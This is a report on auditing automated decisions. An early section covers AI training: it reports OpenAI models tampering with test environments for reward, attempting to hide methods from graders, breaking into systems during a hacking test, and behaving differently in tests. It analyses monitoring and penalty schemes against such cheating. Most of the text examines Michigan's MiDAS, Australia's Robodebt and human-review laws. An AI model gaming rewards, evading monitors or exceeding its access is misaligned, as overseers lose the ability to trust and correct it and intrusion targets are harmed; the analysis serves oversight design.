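Bodkin and colleagues conclude that 17 audits a quarter would give good confidence of detecting a widespread loss of understanding. That is right for a failure rate of 25%, but finding no failures in 17 audits is weak evidence that failures are rare, because the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 16%. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If one overstretched team accounts for most of them, auditors could easily miss it, which is a reason to sample from every team.

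A comprehension audit probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found afterwards that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the model. The audit would have required staff to discuss any anomalies they had noticed in their results, but if nobody had noticed the increase, they could have passed by explaining everything else.

Expecting an audit may do more good than the audit itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They also want failed audits to have no effect on anyone's performance review, so that staff will admit what they don't know. A failure would still hurt the laboratory badly by stopping its release, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how such consequences can make reviewers lenient. This risk of leniency is the main argument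 for outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedding such auditors, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires proof of understanding before development continues.

### Can an audit deter a model?

Deterrence, as described in the section on Medicare, requires someone who knows about the audit, cares about the penalty and can act differently. A finished model loses no money when an auditor catches it, and the auditor's findings don't change the model until developers retrain it. During training, however, there is something like a penalty. Developers reward a model for good results, and whatever it did to get the reward becomes more likely.

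A model in training can come to make an error more often if it is rewarded for the error and nobody catches it, whereas a faulty rule repeats its error at a constant rate. OpenAI found cases in which a model got its reward by tampering with the test environment instead of doing the task as intended, and such tampering became more frequent over one of the training runs it examined.

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure, and a task has no honest solution. If a monitor catches cheating with probability q and only cancels the reward, cheating still earns 1 − q on average, which beats an honest 0 at any detection rate below 100%. The clinic that only had to repay its false claims was in the same position. With an added penalty K for each detected case, cheating stops paying when

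K > (1 − q)/q

A monitor that reads every run and recognises 80% of cheating needs a penalty of just over 0.25. An audit of a random 5% of runs needs a penalty above 19, even with perfect reviewers. Real training is messier, but the comparison suggests why having a machine read every run suits training better than auditing a small sample.

Developers can also reduce the temptation by removing impossible tasks. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another.

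Penalising a model when a monitor detects cheating also rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to hide from automated graders how they had got an answer. None of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read, and it found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Still, a laboratory that trains a model against a monitor can no longer treat the absence of warnings from that monitor as independent evidence that the model is not cheating. It would need another check that is not used in training, such as people reading a random sample of logs.

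If a model can tell a staged test from real work, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, a worry that Rao and colleagues also recorded. OpenAI found a large difference in the opposite direction, with models behaving better under ordinary conditions. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems during the hacking test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they received the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A rate measured in one setting can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another, although these results don't show that the models recognised a test. Auditors should draw their samples from the sessions they want to know about, including the few that the monitor doesn't cover.

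The developer is easier to deter than the model because the developer can lose sales, contracts and the freedom to release models. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. Penalties need care because OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason to search less. A heavy penalty for late notification, with a lighter one for incidents that the developer reports within days, would have left OpenAI free to search while penalising it for the 29 days that passed before its email.

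## Government benefit decisions and the rules on human review

Two government benefit systems caused harm by following their instructions exactly, unlike OpenAI's agents, which broke the company's limits. Michigan's software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Australia's system claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. In both systems, the main error was the rule the software applied, and in Michigan the employees who handled some of the cases applied the same rule. Laws on automated decisions mostly specify when a person must review a case, which does little good if that person also follows a faulty rule.

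### How MiDAS found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against contractors and officials, describes how a case went from suspicion to collection.

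1. The software found a discrepancy between a claimant's statements and an employer's wage records.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If no answer came, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that any false statement was unintentional.
4. It sent notices of the finding, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
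5. If there was no appeal, it demanded repayment with a penalty and interest. It then had tax refunds intercepted, and if those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way of determining whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. It treated a failure to answer the agency's questionnaire as proof of intent. The questionnaire didn't warn people of this, although the agency's previous form had.

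The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. The agency kept such penalties in a fund. Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused by MiDAS, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the fund grew from $3 million to over $69 million within about a year of the launch.

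Many of the discrepancies weren't real. In an earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that MiDAS "spread" a person's income for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven. The software divides $7,800 by 13 and attributes $600 to each week, so he appears to have hidden $600 in each of the last seven weeks.

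A claimant might not have found out in time to object, because the agency posted many questionnaires only to online accounts, which people had little reason to open once their benefits ended. Teddy Broe told the courts that he missed the agency's messages for this reason. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015, at first rejected his appeal as too late, and decided in his favour that November.

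### What the state's review found

The agency's director turned off the automated fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion in the same lawsuit, FindLaw's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make such findings at all. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

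The state then reopened the old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the automated findings examined up to then were wrong. The state's figures don't support applying this rate to more than 60,000 findings, as Kohl does. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts roughly 50,000 cases, including about 28,000 in which an employee had taken some part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those 28,000 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. If the remaining cases with employee involvement were reversed at the same rate, and if 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, about two thirds of the 50,000 were wrong.

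The cases with some staff involvement had an error rate of 47.5%, which is terrible for a process that included a person. Much of this came from averaging wages over a quarter, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversed cases. An employee who followed the agency's instructions made the same mistake as the software, because both used the same "logic trees", or chains of yes-or-no rules.

A reversal didn't always mean that the person was innocent. The agency reversed any finding produced by averaging unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and employers often didn't. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings that nobody could now prove, but the agency had still accused them without evidence.

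### How long repayment took

Michigan's unemployment agency finished its review of fraud determinations two years after the shut-off. In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* that the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation for the rest of the harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. It declared its decision void that September and later returned the money. By then, he had sued on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that the law already gave people other remedies. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), four justices of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating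 their constitutional rights. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected to replacing an older test, under which she would have refused damages. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so it took the facts from the complaint.

The Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages about $6,700 per person before any deductions. Kohl reports that the agency still treats many findings as final because the accused person didn't appeal within 30 days, and that it was still taking some people's wages.

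Correcting old decisions also depends on reaching the people concerned. The agency reconsidered the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, in October 2016 and posted her the new decision. It came back as undeliverable, as several earlier letters had. By then, the agency had collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. (She later signed an agreement admitting fraud, though she maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake.)

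### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In July 2015 its Department of Human Services began using tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a person's total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The department's software therefore divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

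Suppose, using invented rates, that a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, that a recipient can earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and that each further dollar earned reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, with no other income.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
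|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on the benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$450 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$5,850 |

She correctly received A$7,800, but the software would calculate that she owes A$1,950. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight of the year, so a test on people with steady wages would have found nothing wrong.

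People on benefits often don't have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought, as quoted in ANU Reporter, "they can't possibly have done that".

As in Michigan, the person had to disprove the software's conclusion. Explaining the discrepancy might mean finding payslips from years before, and anyone who couldn't explain it owed the debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, an average of A$1,971 each, by reducing their benefits, taking their tax refunds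 or drawing on their bank accounts.

### Rulings that did not stop the scheme

People who appealed often won. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, in which a minister of the next government discusses the scheme, says that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful, but the scheme continued until November 2019.

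The department could have appealed against Carney's decisions or changed its practice. According to The Canberra Times, it did neither, and the Royal Commission found that it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. By not appealing, the department kept the rulings from becoming public and continued to average other people's incomes.

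An appeal corrects only one decision unless someone also looks for others like it. The look-backs described in earlier sections came late because nobody had noticed the error. Here, a tribunal had identified the error and explained it in writing to the department responsible, so repeating it in another person's case was the department's choice.

The Royal Commission, an official inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the tribunal. The Commission recommended that the agency that now pays benefits have a system for identifying rulings that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior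 officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows collection. A similar rule in Michigan would have protected Bauserman's tax refund.

### What refunds left out

Australia cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million under a first settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026.

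This settlement provides up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Group members whose money the government took under an averaged debt can usually choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand itself harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, so some people will have waited over a decade.

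A refund repaired only a small part of the loss. For someone who received the average refund of A$1,971 and the maximum award for psychiatric illness, the refund made up about 4% of the total. The government had also claimed debts from about 52,000 people but collected nothing from them, so it had nothing to refund. Such cases made up a much larger share in Michigan, where only 13% of the people in the reversed cases counted in May 2017 were owed a refund, although all of them had been accused of fraud. Kohl writes that some people accused of fraud through MiDAS filed for bankruptcy or lost their homes.

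Money could not repair the harm to some families. The Federal Court notes many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands, and the settlement includes a category for people who became mentally ill after such a death. The judge said no sum could be adequate for the suffering.

Compensation again went only to people who came forward. About 125,000 claimants registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is equal to 29% of the number who received an unlawful demand. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

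### Why the rule needed a check before launch

Every debt that rested on averaging alone was unlawful, but an audit of whether the software had processed debts correctly could have missed this. Suppose that in 2016 the department had drawn 300 debts at random and asked reviewers to check that the software had taken the right total from the tax office, divided it by the right number of fortnights and applied the right benefit rate. The reviewers might well have found no errors, and by the rule of three they would then have reported an error rate below 1%. If they had found none in 3,000 debts, they would have reported a rate below 0.1%.

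The reviewer detection rate, as defined in the first section, was zero for this error because the reviewers' standard contained the same mistake as the software, so reviewing a larger sample would not have helped. A lawyer could have determined whether the law allowed averaging without opening any cases. A statistician could have found that averaging was inaccurate by testing it on a few dozen people whose fortnightly pay the department already knew.

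Checking the rule is also much cheaper than checking cases, because the cost doesn't grow with the number of decisions. A legal opinion and a trial on old cases costing A$200,000 (an invented figure) would have worked out to 46 cents for each person who later received a demand. Reviewing every case at A$5 each would have cost almost A$2.2 million, and the reviewers would still have averaged the incomes.

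In late 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned in a legal opinion that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, a document for ministers said that the plan would need a change in the law. The next month, officials drew up a proposal for the Cabinet that said no new law was necessary and didn't mention averaging. A check before launch therefore has to be able to stop the launch, or its findings must at least reach the people who decide on it. The Royal Commission recommended that every such proposal say whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question.

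Michigan had warnings too. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. He also said he had not reviewed whether spreading income was legal. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let examiners review the software's proposed decisions, but it had also recommended spreading income when an employer didn't reply and the claimant gave no credible figures.

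Checking the rule would not have caught every error. In 15% of the Michigan reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it had information that arrived after the original decision, and in 5% the person had not been overpaid. Someone has to look at the individual case to find these errors, and laws on human review can help with that.

### Canada's four levels

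Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, comes closest to basing the timing of review on the consequences of an error. Before launching a system, an agency completes and publishes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The result places the system on one of four levels, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

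| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Expert reviews of the system before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may | At least one |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two |

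The directive also requires agencies to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test systems before launch and monitor the results afterwards. Those duties would have mattered more for Robodebt than the third column of the table.

Levels let agencies focus reviewers' time where mistakes are hardest to undo, in line with the break-even calculation in the first section. But each agency assesses its own system, and may judge reversibility by what it can undo in its own accounts. A debt looks reversible because the agency can cancel it and return the money, so an agency might have rated Robodebt level II, where software may decide alone. If it had considered how a wrong demand for several thousand dollars affects someone living on benefits, it would probably have chosen level III.

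### The right to a human in Europe and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits an organisation from making a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

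The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's click counts as human involvement, an organisation can avoid the article without changing how it makes decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

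Mendyk's case shows how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. A witness for the Michigan agency said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against her. But in the records, each change of status was marked "batch", which meant an automatic step. The changes came within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general prohibition and lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the people affected about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which should prevent organisations from counting approval without any real consideration as review.

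There is a good case for this approach where errors are rare and easy to reverse. Most people get an immediate answer, and reviewers spend their time on cases where someone has a reason to object and can supply facts the software lacked. But it relies on people learning of the decision and being able to respond, and those who respond are not typical of everyone affected. It would have done little for Michigan claimants whose notices went to accounts they no longer used. Robodebt's victims had the right to appeal to an independent tribunal, which is stronger than a right to review by the same organisation, but the tribunal's rulings protected only those who appealed.

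A right to contest would work better if the agency suspended collection until the dispute ended, and if a successful challenge to a rule obliged the agency to re-examine every decision made under it. The second requirement would have started that re-examination in March 2017, with Carney's first ruling.

### Two checks on a face, one on a refusal

The EU's AI Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares a person's face or other physical features with a database to identify them without their taking part. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

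Checking first makes sense here because a wrong match can lead to an arrest, and a later review can't undo a night in a cell. If each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. But their mistakes may not be independent. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph can easily make the same mistake, and the second will tend to agree if the first one's answer is already on the screen.

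Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to approve treatment as medically necessary without human review. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary.

In an invented example, an insurer receives 100,000 requests and its software would refuse 8,000. Clinicians review those 8,000, and the other 92,000 patients don't wait. As in Medicare's WISeR model, a wrong approval mainly costs the payer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to look for wrong approvals later, but little reason to look for wrong refusals.

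The same asymmetry would have suited MiDAS, with the software allowed to close a flagged case in the claimant's favour but only an employee allowed to find fraud. It doesn't suit every medical decision. In Utah's prescription pilot, a wrong approval can send a dangerous drug to a patient, whereas an unnecessary referral usually causes only a short wait. A rule that required a doctor only for refusals would let the riskier decisions, the approvals, go through without one.

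### Can required review become a formality?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that requiring human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, since they tend to follow the software's advice whether it is good or bad. The second is that the requirement makes faulty software look safe, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected, and the employee who reviews the decisions takes the blame when the software fails.

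Evidence from other fields supports the first point, including the finding that users of coding agents approved nearly everything. MiDAS supports both points. Michigan could truthfully say that staff had taken part in about 28,000 cases, but almost half of the findings reviewed from that group were wrong. Even CSG's plan for human review would have made it easier to agree with the software, because an examiner who agreed could have closed the case, while one who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

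The Michigan agency reversed 47.5% of the cases that involved staff and 93% of the fully automated ones. This gap is weak evidence that human involvement helped, because cases were not assigned to staff at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. The reasons for the reversals are better evidence. What reviewers learned by contacting claimants changed about 1,000 of the 6,872 overturned findings. A reviewer who can gather new facts and depart from the rule does a different job from one who follows the same logic tree as the software.

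Another reply doesn't depend on accuracy. People accused of fraud may reasonably want someone to hear their explanation and take responsibility for the decision, even if that person is no better than the software at spotting errors. Green's argument is weaker against human review for this purpose, although a reviewer who has two minutes and no power to change the result doesn't serve it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision, and then show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. Testing oversight need not be expensive. Michigan could have given examiners a few hundred old cases with known outcomes, including some false accusations produced by averaging, and counted how many of the false accusations they rejected.
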